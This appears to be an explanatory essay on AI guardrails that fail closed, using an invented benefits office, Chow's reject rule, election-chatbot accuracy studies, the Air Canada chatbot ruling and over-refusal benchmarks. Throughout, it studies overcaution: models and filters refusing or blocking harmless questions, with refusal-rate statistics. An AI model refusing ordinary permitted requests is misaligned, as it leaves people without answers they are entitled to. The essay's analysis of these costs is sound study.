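# The costs of replacing AI answers with stock safe replies

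## What failing closed means and what it replaces

Many services that answer the public's questions with a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text, check each answer before the user sees it. If an answer fails the check, the service withholds it and shows a fixed text that someone approved in advance, such as "I can't help with that. Please call our office." Engineers call this failing closed, and the fixed text is a stock reply. Failing closed keeps some wrong or harmful answers from reaching users, but it also withholds correct answers from people who needed them, and the stock reply may be of no use to them. How often that happens, and to whom, depends on choices about when to block, what to show, how to word it and what to measure afterwards.

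A benefits office illustrates those choices well because its rules are intricate and its mistakes cost people money. The example used from here on is an invented office with invented figures. Its assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, in English and Spanish, about who qualifies, when payments arrive and how to appeal. That volume is high, but real offices have reason to want an assistant that can handle it. Some UK government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to the government announcement *Millions to get faster easier access to government support*, which also cites research suggesting that an assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions. The announcement describes GOV.UK Chat, which draws its answers from the UK government's published guidance. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that the assistant handled more than 15,000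 questions in the weeks after a quiet launch on 26 March 2026. The invented office's assistant handles questions at roughly ten times that rate.

### The path of one answer

Suppose a claimant types, "My hours at work were cut. Will my food benefit go up?" GOV.UK Chat is a useful example of how a system handles such a question, because the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a description of how it works in October 2025.

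The first check runs before any model generates text. A simple pattern rule scans the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. A claimant at the benefits office who added a phone number to be helpful would have their question rejected at this step.

If the question passes, a language model sorts it by type (a greeting, a request for personal advice, a question that the guidance can answer) and chooses how to respond. A search then finds the relevant passages, and the model writes a draft from them.

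Then comes the check on the draft. GOV.UK Chat sends the text through a language model a second time, and the user receives the answer only if it passes. The developers' own documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes this as a further call to the model with a set of rules, and gives as examples of unwanted content personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. ("Guardrail" is the trade's word for such a check.)

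Microsoft checks questions and answers with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, they grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level severity scale. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets its customers ban words or topics. According to AWS's *UpdateGuardrail*, customers can also set a numerical threshold for grounding, meaning how well its source material supports an answer. Any check can run out of time, in which case the service has a draft answer but no result from the check.

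The last step is to replace the blocked content. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the system substitutes a preset message. The customer has to write two messages of at most 500 characters each, one for blocked questions and one for blocked answers. Each message has one field, so an office that serves people in English and Spanish must fit both languages into 500 characters, set up a second guardrail or handle the translation in its own software. Microsoft supplies no message. When its filter blocks a complete answer, the office's software normally receives an empty result with a code that gives the reason, so the office must decide in advance what the claimant will read.

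### Closed, open and the confusing names

A system fails closed if it withholds the AI's answer whenever a check fails or cannot be run. It fails open if it lets the answer through in those circumstances. Both definitions cover two different events. Either the answer did not pass a working check, or the check itself broke down and nobody knows whether the answer was good.

A service can treat an answer that fails a check differently from a check that breaks down. TrueFoundry, a vendor of software for managing AI models, offers three settings. "Enforce" blocks the answer in both cases. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks an answer that fails the check but lets an answer through if the check breaks down. "Audit" lets everything through and keeps a log, so an operator can see what a check would block before enforcing it.

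Vendors set different defaults for when a check cannot run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the accompanying data, which developers must know to look for. OpenAI's toolkit for adding guardrails also continues by default. LangWatch's software instead replaces the response with an error code unless the customer opts out.

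OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls that default "Fail-Safe Mode". OpenAI calls the stricter setting "Fail-Secure Mode". The first name can mislead anyone comparing products, because people in computer security have long used "fail-safe" for the opposite behaviour, denial. The glossary from NIST, the US federal standards agency, does not settle the matter. It defines *fail safe* as a way of shutting down that prevents damage, but adds that the failure might still compromise security. A buyer will learn more by asking what the user sees when the check is down than by relying on the labels.

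*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that whether a system fails open or closed is often an accident. Teams give the check a fraction of the computing capacity they give the main model, so when traffic surges, the check is the first part to overload. It starts timing out, and the system fails in a way that no one chose. This is one engineer's account, not a measurement, but the benefits office shows how it could happen. The assistant gets about 140 questions an hour on average. On a morning when a payment is late, it might get many times that, nearly all of them asking where the money is. If the check overloads and the system fails closed, everyone gets the stock reply on the day they most need an answer. If it fails open, the office gives out unchecked answers on its busiest day of the month. Both outcomes are bad, but the office should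 at least decide beforehand which one to accept.

### Where the idea comes from

The preference for denial goes back to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in shared computers. One of their eight design principles was "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They argued that a flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep people out, which they soon notice, while a flaw in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

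The principle is still standard. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of security weaknesses, revised in October 2026, gives "Failing Open" as another name for the weakness of falling back to a less secure state. It cites the 1975 paper and lists the usual cause as designers wanting to keep the product working to save on administration and support.

In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci points out that the orthodox view assumes the purpose of a system is to let people use information. In such a system, denial is safe because someone who is refused more access still has everything they had before. Massacci objects that many systems now control physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters rebooted to restore it, failed, rebooted again and eventually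 shut down, and residents spent a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand. In software terms, each reboot was a proper response to an error. Massacci also notes that a US government catalogue of security measures includes an instruction for organisations to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, but doesn't explain how.

Refusing may not be safe for an assistant that answers questions about benefits, even though it only provides information. First, users are less likely to notice a mistaken refusal. An employee who can't open their own files knows that something is wrong and complains, but a claimant who reads "I can't help with that" doesn't know that a correct answer existed a second earlier, and so has nothing to report. The self-correction that made refusal the better error in 1975 is therefore largely missing. Second, the claimant is no worse off than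 before only if they can still get the answer elsewhere before they need it, and an appeal deadline can pass in the meantime.

### Kinds of stock reply

Most stock replies belong to one of four kinds, or combine them. The examples are what the benefits office might show.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that request." |
| Generic referral | "For help with this question, please contact the benefits office." |
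| Approved legal wording | "Information provided herein is general in nature and does not constitute a determination of eligibility." |
| Menu of topics | "I can answer questions about applying, payment dates, reporting a change and appeals." |

Real stock replies can be blunter. In *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, by the business software maker Infor, the whole text of a sample response is "Blocked due to policy violation." The data behind the message record that the trigger was violence and that the problem was in the question, but the text mentions neither. *Output guardrails*, a record of design decisions by GOV.UK Chat's developers, weighs a single general failure message against one that names the check the answer failed.

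### Who wrote the refusal

When a model declines a question, it writes the refusal itself. The wording varies, can refer to the question, and is usually in the user's language. A stock reply comes from the software around the model. The software discards the model's draft, which may have been excellent, and sends a replacement that contains nothing from the question or the draft.

One developer's complaint, *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, shows the difference. The developer's health assistant used only public-health documents about vaccination and had instructions to stay factual and conservative. Microsoft's filter still blocked some questions that repeated vaccine misinformation, while similar questions about vaccine safety went through. Because the filter, not the model, stopped these questions, the assistant could not correct the misinformation. If the answers would have been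 harmless, as the developer maintains, these were false triggers.

From the outside, a model's refusal and a substituted reply can be impossible to tell apart. In July 2025 another Microsoft customer, Yoshioka (2025), reported that a Japanese word for a bean-filled pancake, sent on its own, always got the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The same word with its first two characters in a different Japanese script got a normal response. Yoshioka had already switched off every content filter available to him. The reply is worded like a model's refusal, but it looks more like a substitution because it came back every time.

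Most experiments on refusal, including the benchmarks for over-refusal (a model's own habit of declining harmless requests), put questions to a model and study what it writes. People also test the checks. Artificial Analysis, for instance, compared guardrail models on the share of unsafe content they caught and the share of safe content they allowed, but those scores don't cover what a blocked user reads or does next. Applying findings about model refusals to stock replies is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for questions such as whether people resent an unexplained "no", but much weaker for rates, because a claimant's question has to get past both the model's own caution and the check, and a figure for one leaves out the other.

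### Four costs, and why operators accept them

The first effect of replacing an answer with a stock reply is that the user doesn't get the answer. At the benefits office, each percentage point of answers blocked by mistake means 1,000 lost answers a month. GOV.UK Chat gives some sense of how often users go without an answer. It answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Safety checks don't account for all of the other 12%, since some users had phrased their questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence.

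Users may also not understand a stock reply, and the legal wording in the table is a plausible example. Or they may give up before getting help from any channel, which is abandonment. As of March 2026, GOV.UK Chat could not hand anyone over to a human adviser, so people who wanted to discuss their own case had to start again elsewhere, and presumably some never did.

The fourth cost is an unequal burden. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation states that the company trained and tested its main filters on eight languages and that quality might vary in others. The list includes English and Spanish, which the benefits office uses, but not Vietnamese, so the filters may work less well for a claimant who writes in Vietnamese. Even a check that works equally well in English and Spanish leads to unequal results if the Spanish stock reply is a poor translation.

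Operators know at least some of this and fail closed anyway, for defensible reasons. A model's drafts vary from one question to the next, and no one can read 100,000 of them a month, but a lawyer can review four stock replies in two languages in a morning. The office then knows exactly what it will tell people. That limits its liability and also protects claimants, because someone who acts on a wrong answer about eligibility may lose money or have to pay it back. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a team that consulted legal advisers and content designers on its guardrails, and that would rather give a partial answer, or none, than a misleading one. The guardrails also stopped all 508 attempts in the two pilots to trick the system into responding inappropriately. That is a real benefit, but it concerns people who were trying to break the assistant. The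 pilots' other 25,000 or so questions came mostly from people who wanted to know about tax, benefits or visas, and the count of blocked attacks doesn't show how many of them also triggered the guardrails.

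## Deciding when to withhold an answer

The GOV.UK Chat team would rather give no answer than a misleading one. No service can follow that preference completely, because every answer has some chance of misleading someone. The benefits office therefore has to decide how likely an error must be before it sends the stock reply instead. A rule for this kind of decision dates from 1970.

### Chow's rule

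In that year C. K. Chow published a paper on pattern recognition, in which a machine assigns each input to a category, for example by reading a handwritten digit. Chow's machine could also decline to choose, which researchers call the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the version of the problem that assigns a cost to each outcome. In its simplest form, a correct choice costs 0, a wrong one costs 1, and declining costs c, an amount between 0 and 1. If the machine chooses, its average cost equals its chance of being wrong, so it should decline when that chance is greater than c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule in terms of confidence, saying that the machine should decline when the probability of the most likely category is no more than 1 − c.

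An assistant needs a slightly fuller version, because a correct answer does the user some good and a stock reply might too. Let V be the value of a correct answer to the user, H the harm of a wrong one, and p the chance that the answer is wrong. Let D be the residual value of the stock reply to the user. V, H and D share one scale, on which zero means the user is no better or worse off than if they had never asked.

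If the service shows the answer, the user gains V with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p. On average, then, showing the answer is worth (1 − p)V − pH. The stock reply is worth D. Withholding is better when

D > (1 − p)V − pH

which rearranges to

p > (V − D) / (V + H)

Chow's c is what a user loses when the service withholds a correct answer, divided by how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than a correct one.

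Suppose the benefits office sets V at 1 and judges that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so H is 9. The threshold then depends on the stock reply.

| Effect of the stock reply on the claimant | D | Withhold if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| As good as a correct answer | 1 | 0% |
| Gets them halfway | 0.5 | 5% |
| Helps a little | 0.2 | 8% |
| No help | 0 | 10% |
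| Leaves them worse off | −0.5 | 15% |

A designer who assumes that nothing is lost when a stock reply replaces a correct answer is using the first row. The threshold there is zero, so the service should withhold any answer that could be wrong, which means every answer. A team that counts its wrong answers but not the correct ones it withheld is making the same assumption, though few people would say that "I can't help with that request" is as good as a correct answer.

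The last row covers stock replies that do harm, such as convincing an eligible claimant that they don't qualify. In that case, the office should tolerate more risk in the AI answers it shows, at least until it has fixed the reply. Conversely, the better the stock reply is, the more often the office should use it.

H can move the threshold even further. If D stays at 0.2 and a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, as might be true of a question about opening hours, the threshold is 40%. For a question about an appeal deadline, the office might set H at 99, which lowers the threshold to 0.8%. The formula in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* lets the threshold vary by question, because the penalty for declining can differ with each input. A single threshold for the whole service would block too many answers about opening hours and let through too many about appeals.

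### A case for failing closed

Questions about how to vote are good candidates for failing closed. The rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, and they change from one election to the next. A voter misled by a wrong answer also can't vote after the polls close. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who relies on an outdated answer can miss a deadline or submit an incomplete application.

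A US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools before the November 2026 midterm elections. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten.

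With V at 1 and H at 9, an error rate of 13.9% is above the 10% threshold for a stock reply that is no help at all, so even a bare refusal would be better than the average answer. Claude's and Copilot's error rates are above every threshold in the table, and ChatGPT's is roughly 10%.

That calculation counts the full harm for every error, but some errors are trivial. Gardner also reports that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. If those answers are all among the 13.9%, each does the full harm of 9, and the remaining 8% are only useless and count as zero, then showing the answer is worth 0.861 − (0.059 × 9), or about 0.33. Withholding it is right only if the stock reply is worth more.

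A stock reply that only declines ("I can't answer questions about voting") probably serves voters worse than the chatbot's answer. It leaves them where they started, so D, the value of the stock reply, is about zero. A reply that links to the state's official lookup page might be worth 0.5 or more, because the voter is one click from the current rules. In a statement on its research, States United calls the state's official election website the best source for such questions. Under these assumptions, the chatbot should withhold its answer only when the stock reply includes the link.

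The value of 0.5 is a guess, and it would be lower for some voters. In Gardner's test, only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish. People may also ignore the link. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a similar point about using AI to choose between candidates. "It is important to think about what is the alternative," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), adding that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots had since become more accurate.

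The AI companies have mostly kept answering, while improving the answer or adding a link. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that sends people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, the banner appears alongside Claude's usual answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes feeding data from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, directly into ChatGPT, with links to official sources. In terms of the rule, better data lowers p, and a link beside the answer lowers H only for users who check it.

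### Why an average is not enough

The p in the rule is the chance that one particular answer is wrong, and an average error rate can be a poor guide to it. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models 15 practical voting questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, but the rate was 7% for Georgia and 28% for Ohio. On four questions, seven to nine of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate.

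One of the four cases concerned Arizona voters whose signatures on mail ballots officials can't verify. Every model except Google's Gemini gave the deadline for fixing the problem as five business days after Election Day, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so a voter relying on the old rule would have expected to have until the 10th, two days after the actual deadline.

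The wording of the question also mattered. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number but still counts a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number, and four of those explained that a matching signature could replace it. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is more likely to ask the broader question, and so to get an answer that leaves it out.

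These figures probably overstate the errors a typical voter would see, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent rule changes. They also asked each model each question only once, so chance accounts for some of the spread. They warn that developer interfaces, which they used for five of the six models, may lack the safeguards in consumer products.

The average also depends on what counts as wrong. Another 16% of the English answers were correct at their core but unclear or incomplete in ways that could still cause a voter to fail. If the office counts these as errors, the rate rises from 12% to about 29%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error in another test, by Forum AI. The tests used different questions and definitions, so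 an operator can't use any of these rates as p for its own assistant.

An office that relies on its average error rate can end up showing answers it should withhold. Suppose nine in ten questions to the benefits office are routine, and the assistant's drafts get 3% of them wrong. The other tenth concern complicated households or rules that have just changed, and the drafts get half of those wrong. The average error rate is 7.7%, just under the 8% threshold for a stock reply worth 0.2, so the office shows every answer, including those to the harder questions.

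| Policy | Average value per question |
|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 0.20 |
| Show everything | 0.23 |
| Show routine answers, withhold the hard ones | 0.65 |

Showing every answer and withholding every answer have about the same value here. Deciding separately for routine and hard questions nearly triples the value of the service.

Separating them perfectly isn't possible. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the harm from each kind of error is usually unknown too. The first problem is less serious than it sounds because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the threshold is 8%, the office doesn't need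 to know whether an answer has a 1% or a 4% chance of being wrong. Close to the threshold it is easy to pick the wrong side, but doing so does little harm. If an answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, for example, showing it is worth 0.1 and the stock reply 0.2.

An answer can fail the check and still have a low p. The office needs to know what share of the answers that fail the check are wrong, which depends partly on how rare wrong answers are overall.

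When the check breaks down, the office has learned nothing about the answer, so p is the error rate of unchecked drafts. If that rate is 4% and the threshold is 8%, the office should let answers through while the check is down, even though it withholds answers that fail a working check. TrueFoundry's "Enforce But Ignore On Error" setting does this. The reasoning assumes that the check breaks down on ordinary days with ordinary questions. On the morning of a late payment, drafts that quote the published payment dates may all be wrong. "Please call our office" is also less useful that morning, because the lines are busy. A short notice about the delay, written in advance, would be better than either the drafts or the usual stock reply.

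### Whose costs count

So far V, H and D have measured what is at stake for the user, but the operator chooses the threshold and also has something at stake. A Canadian case shows how the operator's stakes can differ from the user's.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for a partial refund and didn't get one.

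Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found that the airline had been negligent and awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

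The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt relied on the answer anyway, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A link beside a doubtful answer may therefore not prevent harm to the customer or remove the operator's liability.

If the chatbot had shown a stock reply telling Moffatt to phone the airline, Moffatt might have ended up just as uninformed and out of pocket, but without a misleading statement to sue over. Moffatt did phone that same day to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after travel. Such liability makes a wrong answer expensive for the operator, while a useless stock reply still costs it almost nothing.

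The threshold can change a lot depending on whose interests D and H reflect. The benefits office might put D at 0.9, because stock replies rarely lead to complaints, and H at 19, because a wrong answer could bring a legal claim and bad publicity. These values give a threshold of 0.5%, while a claimant with a D of 0.2 and an H of 9 has a threshold of 8%. The office would therefore withhold an answer with a 3% chance of being wrong, even though that answer is worth 0.7 to the claimant and the stock reply is worth only 0.2. If the designers work out both thresholds, they can see how much of the caution protects claimants and how much protects the office.

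An operator can also withhold too few answers. When a claimant acts on a wrong answer and later has to repay the money, the office may lose nothing, and without liability it has little reason to care about H. Rulings like Moffatt's help by shifting some of that cost onto the operator.

The ruling is a limited guide. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. The legal test was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, so a company that checks its answers properly may have a defence even when one of them is wrong. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so it is unclear whether suitable terms could have protected it. The duty of care came from a commercial relationship, which a public benefits office doesn't have with its claimants.

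### Harms too rare to measure

The rule works best for harms that people are used to valuing in money, such as a lost payment or a full-price air fare. It is much less convincing when an answer could kill someone. Suppose a claimant with diabetes asks the benefits assistant how to make their insulin last until their coverage starts. If the office counts a death as a million times worse than missing a correct answer, and D is 0.2, the threshold is about one in 1.25 million.

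Nobody can estimate p that precisely. To be 95% confident that fatal errors were rarer than that, the office would have to review about 3.75 million comparable answers without finding one. That is more than three years of its entire traffic, and very few of those questions are about insulin. The million is also arbitrary, and changing it would change the threshold in proportion. Another objection is moral: an average lets many small conveniences outweigh one death, even though the people who enjoy the conveniences are not the person who dies. On this view, the office should forbid such answers outright instead of pretending to calculate.

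An outright ban is difficult to justify because withholding an answer can also kill. A claimant who reads "I can't help with that request" may ration the insulin anyway, without learning that doing so is dangerous or where to get an emergency supply. Let q be the chance that the stock reply leads to the same death. D is then roughly −qH, and the threshold becomes (V + qH) / (V + H). As H grows, V matters less and the threshold approaches q. The office then has to judge whether the answer or the stock reply is more likely to cause a death, without deciding whether a death is worth a million or ten million lost answers. A doctor or pharmacist can often make that comparison without knowing either probability precisely.

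This reply only partly answers the objection. When someone asks for instructions for making a poison, withholding carries no comparable risk, so q is close to zero and a flat ban is sensible. Any plausible value for a death gives the same result. The office can ban a short list of such topics and use the threshold for everything else. The list has to stay narrow, because a ban on every question that mentions a drug would also block a claimant who only wants to know whether their plan covers insulin.

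## Measuring how often harmless questions are blocked

Counting stock replies isn't enough to tell how many are false triggers, like the blocked question about insulin coverage. The share of false triggers depends on how many questions are unsafe to answer, how many of those the check catches, and how many harmless questions it blocks.

### Why most blocked questions can be harmless

Suppose 0.5% of the benefits office's 100,000 monthly questions are unsafe to answer, and the check blocks 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 450 of the 500 unsafe questions and 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless ones. About 82% of the 2,440 questions that get the stock reply are harmless.

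Harmless questions outnumber unsafe ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly blocking 2% of the harmless questions produces more blocks than blocking every unsafe one. The table changes one number at a time.

| | Unsafe questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Harmless share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 450 | 1,990 | 82% |
| Check catches 99% of unsafe questions | 495 | 1,990 | 80% |
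| Check catches 70% of unsafe questions | 350 | 1,990 | 85% |
| 0.1% of questions are unsafe | 90 | 1,998 | 96% |
| 5% of questions are unsafe | 4,500 | 1,900 | 30% |
| Check blocks 5% of harmless questions | 450 | 4,975 | 92% |
| Check blocks 0.5% of harmless questions | 450 | 498 | 53% |

Catching more unsafe questions barely changes the mix of harmless and unsafe questions among those blocked. The share of all questions that are unsafe affects that mix far more, but the office is unlikely to know this share because the unsafe questions that aren't caught look like any others in the log.

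An office can be right to block four harmless questions for every unsafe one. At the starting point, blocked answers have an 18% chance of harm. With a harm of 9 and a stock reply worth 0.2, an answer should be withheld when its chance of harm is above 8%, so blocking is right on average. If only 0.1% of questions are unsafe, the chance of harm among blocked answers falls to 4%, below that threshold, and claimants would be better off if the office showed them everything the check now blocks.

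### Benchmarks of questions that look risky

Most published figures on over-refusal come from benchmarks made of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The first was *XSTest*, a small set that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for instance from killing a Python process (a running program) to killing a person. The unsafe prompts help identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

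Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It seemed to react to single words, refusing, for example, to explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. A model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. The test soon became too easy for newer models, and Llama 3 could answer nearly all 250 safe prompts.

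*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) automated the writing of test prompts. A model with few safety restrictions produced 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that should be safe to answer. Three other models voted on the rewrites, and the benchmark kept the ones that a majority judged safe, about 80,000. The voters wrongly passed 16% of toxic prompts. But if 10% of the rewrites were toxic and the voters passed 96% of the safe ones, only 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be toxic, because safe rewrites would far outnumber toxic ones.

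A harder set of about 1,000 prompts contains only those that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full benchmark and 99.8% of the hard set. On the hard set, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% and GPT-4o 6.7%. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most developers had made their models safer but also too quick to refuse safe prompts, though GPT-4o and a few other models did well on both measures.

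*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents two benchmarks, one of single prompts and one of multi-turn conversations, because real users often ask several questions in a row. The first has 580 prompts, of which 340 are safe. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partially refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, and Qwen2-VL refused 27.4%. The second has 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or a German lesson, each with 20 prompts that are safe in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered about 70% of prompts over the first five turns but 56% over all 20.

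Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to small deviations that build up from one reply to the next, but another possible cause is missing context. After the first turn, the model received the new prompt and up to four of its own earlier replies, but not the description of the scenario. Without that description, some refusals may have been reasonable. A check that reads only the latest draft also lacks this context.

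### Why a refusal rate misranks models

A model can look safe by refusing nearly everything. Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, corrects for that:

J = share of unsafe prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses every unsafe prompt and no harmless one scores 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, whether it refuses all of them or none. A negative score means the model refuses harmless prompts more often than unsafe ones.

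*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models in May 2026. Its prompts come in 47 sets of three, all about biology. Each set applies one task, such as designing a molecule that binds to a protein, to three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. Each model received every prompt five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

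| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless target refused | Highest-risk target refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

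A buyer who judged safety by refusal rate would choose Kimi K2.6, which hardly distinguished harmless questions from dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J.

A weakness of J is that it depends on which prompts are counted as unsafe, so one model can have two correct values. The prompts about the highest-risk targets describe legitimate research, and no expert judged whether refusing them was right. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculated J with 15 prompts that openly asked for something harmful. Gemini refused 96% of those, which raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which includes later models, uses this second version and gives Grok 4.20 a J of 0.97.

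J also gives both error rates equal weight, however rare unsafe questions are. The benefits office's check has a J of 0.90 − 0.02, or 0.88. A stricter check that caught 99% of unsafe questions and blocked 10% of harmless ones would score slightly higher, at 0.89. Each month it would catch 45 more unsafe questions and block 7,960 more harmless ones. With the values used above, each extra catch gains 9.2 and each extra false trigger loses 0.8, so the total gain is 414 and the total loss is 6,368. J is useful for comparing models on one set of prompts, but an office choosing a filter setting has to use its own traffic and values for catches and false triggers.

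### Blocks caused by low confidence

A grounding check blocks answers for weak support, not for danger, so its false triggers are usually correct answers that the user never saw.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured how often models wrongly say they don't know an answer. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia articles. Since developers train most models on Wikipedia, the researchers treated every question as answerable and every "I don't know" as a false refusal. By that standard, Llama 3.1 405B wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 26.84% of the time, the lowest rate among 13 models. GPT-4o refused only 4.13% of the questions but was wrong in 45.15% of its answers.

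| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 316 | 116 | 568 |
| GPT-4o | 526 | 433 | 41 |

GPT-4o gave 210 more right answers and 317 more wrong ones. If a refusal neither helps nor harms the user, GPT-4o is better for the user only when a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of trivia. For benefits questions with a harm of 9, both models' error rates are far above the threshold, so neither should answer from memory.

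Those models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) applies the same method to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word.

Some of the refusals that Bang and colleagues counted as "false" may not have been, because the model might have got the answer wrong even if it was in the training data, and nobody can check an answer that was never written. A service that blocks drafts can avoid this problem because someone can read the blocked draft. The service should also record why it blocked each one. If it blocks many correct drafts for low confidence, the published guidance may have gaps or the search may be poor, while harmless drafts blocked as dangerous point to a problem with the filter.

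### Why benchmarks can't give the rate in real traffic

Over-refusal benchmarks use prompts that models are likely to refuse because, as Cui and colleagues note, a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals. A model's refusal rate on these benchmarks is therefore a poor estimate of how often it refuses ordinary users.

Suppose 1% of the office's harmless questions sound alarming, such as "What happens to my payments if I die?" The check blocks 40% of those and 0.1% of the others. A benchmark made up of alarming-sounding questions would give a rate of 40%, but the check would block only about 0.5% of all the harmless questions the office receives. To estimate that overall rate from the benchmark, the office would also need to know how common alarming-sounding questions are and how often the check blocks other harmless questions. Benchmarks also miss triggers that nobody would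 think to include, such as the Japanese pancake that set off a refusal in Microsoft's service.

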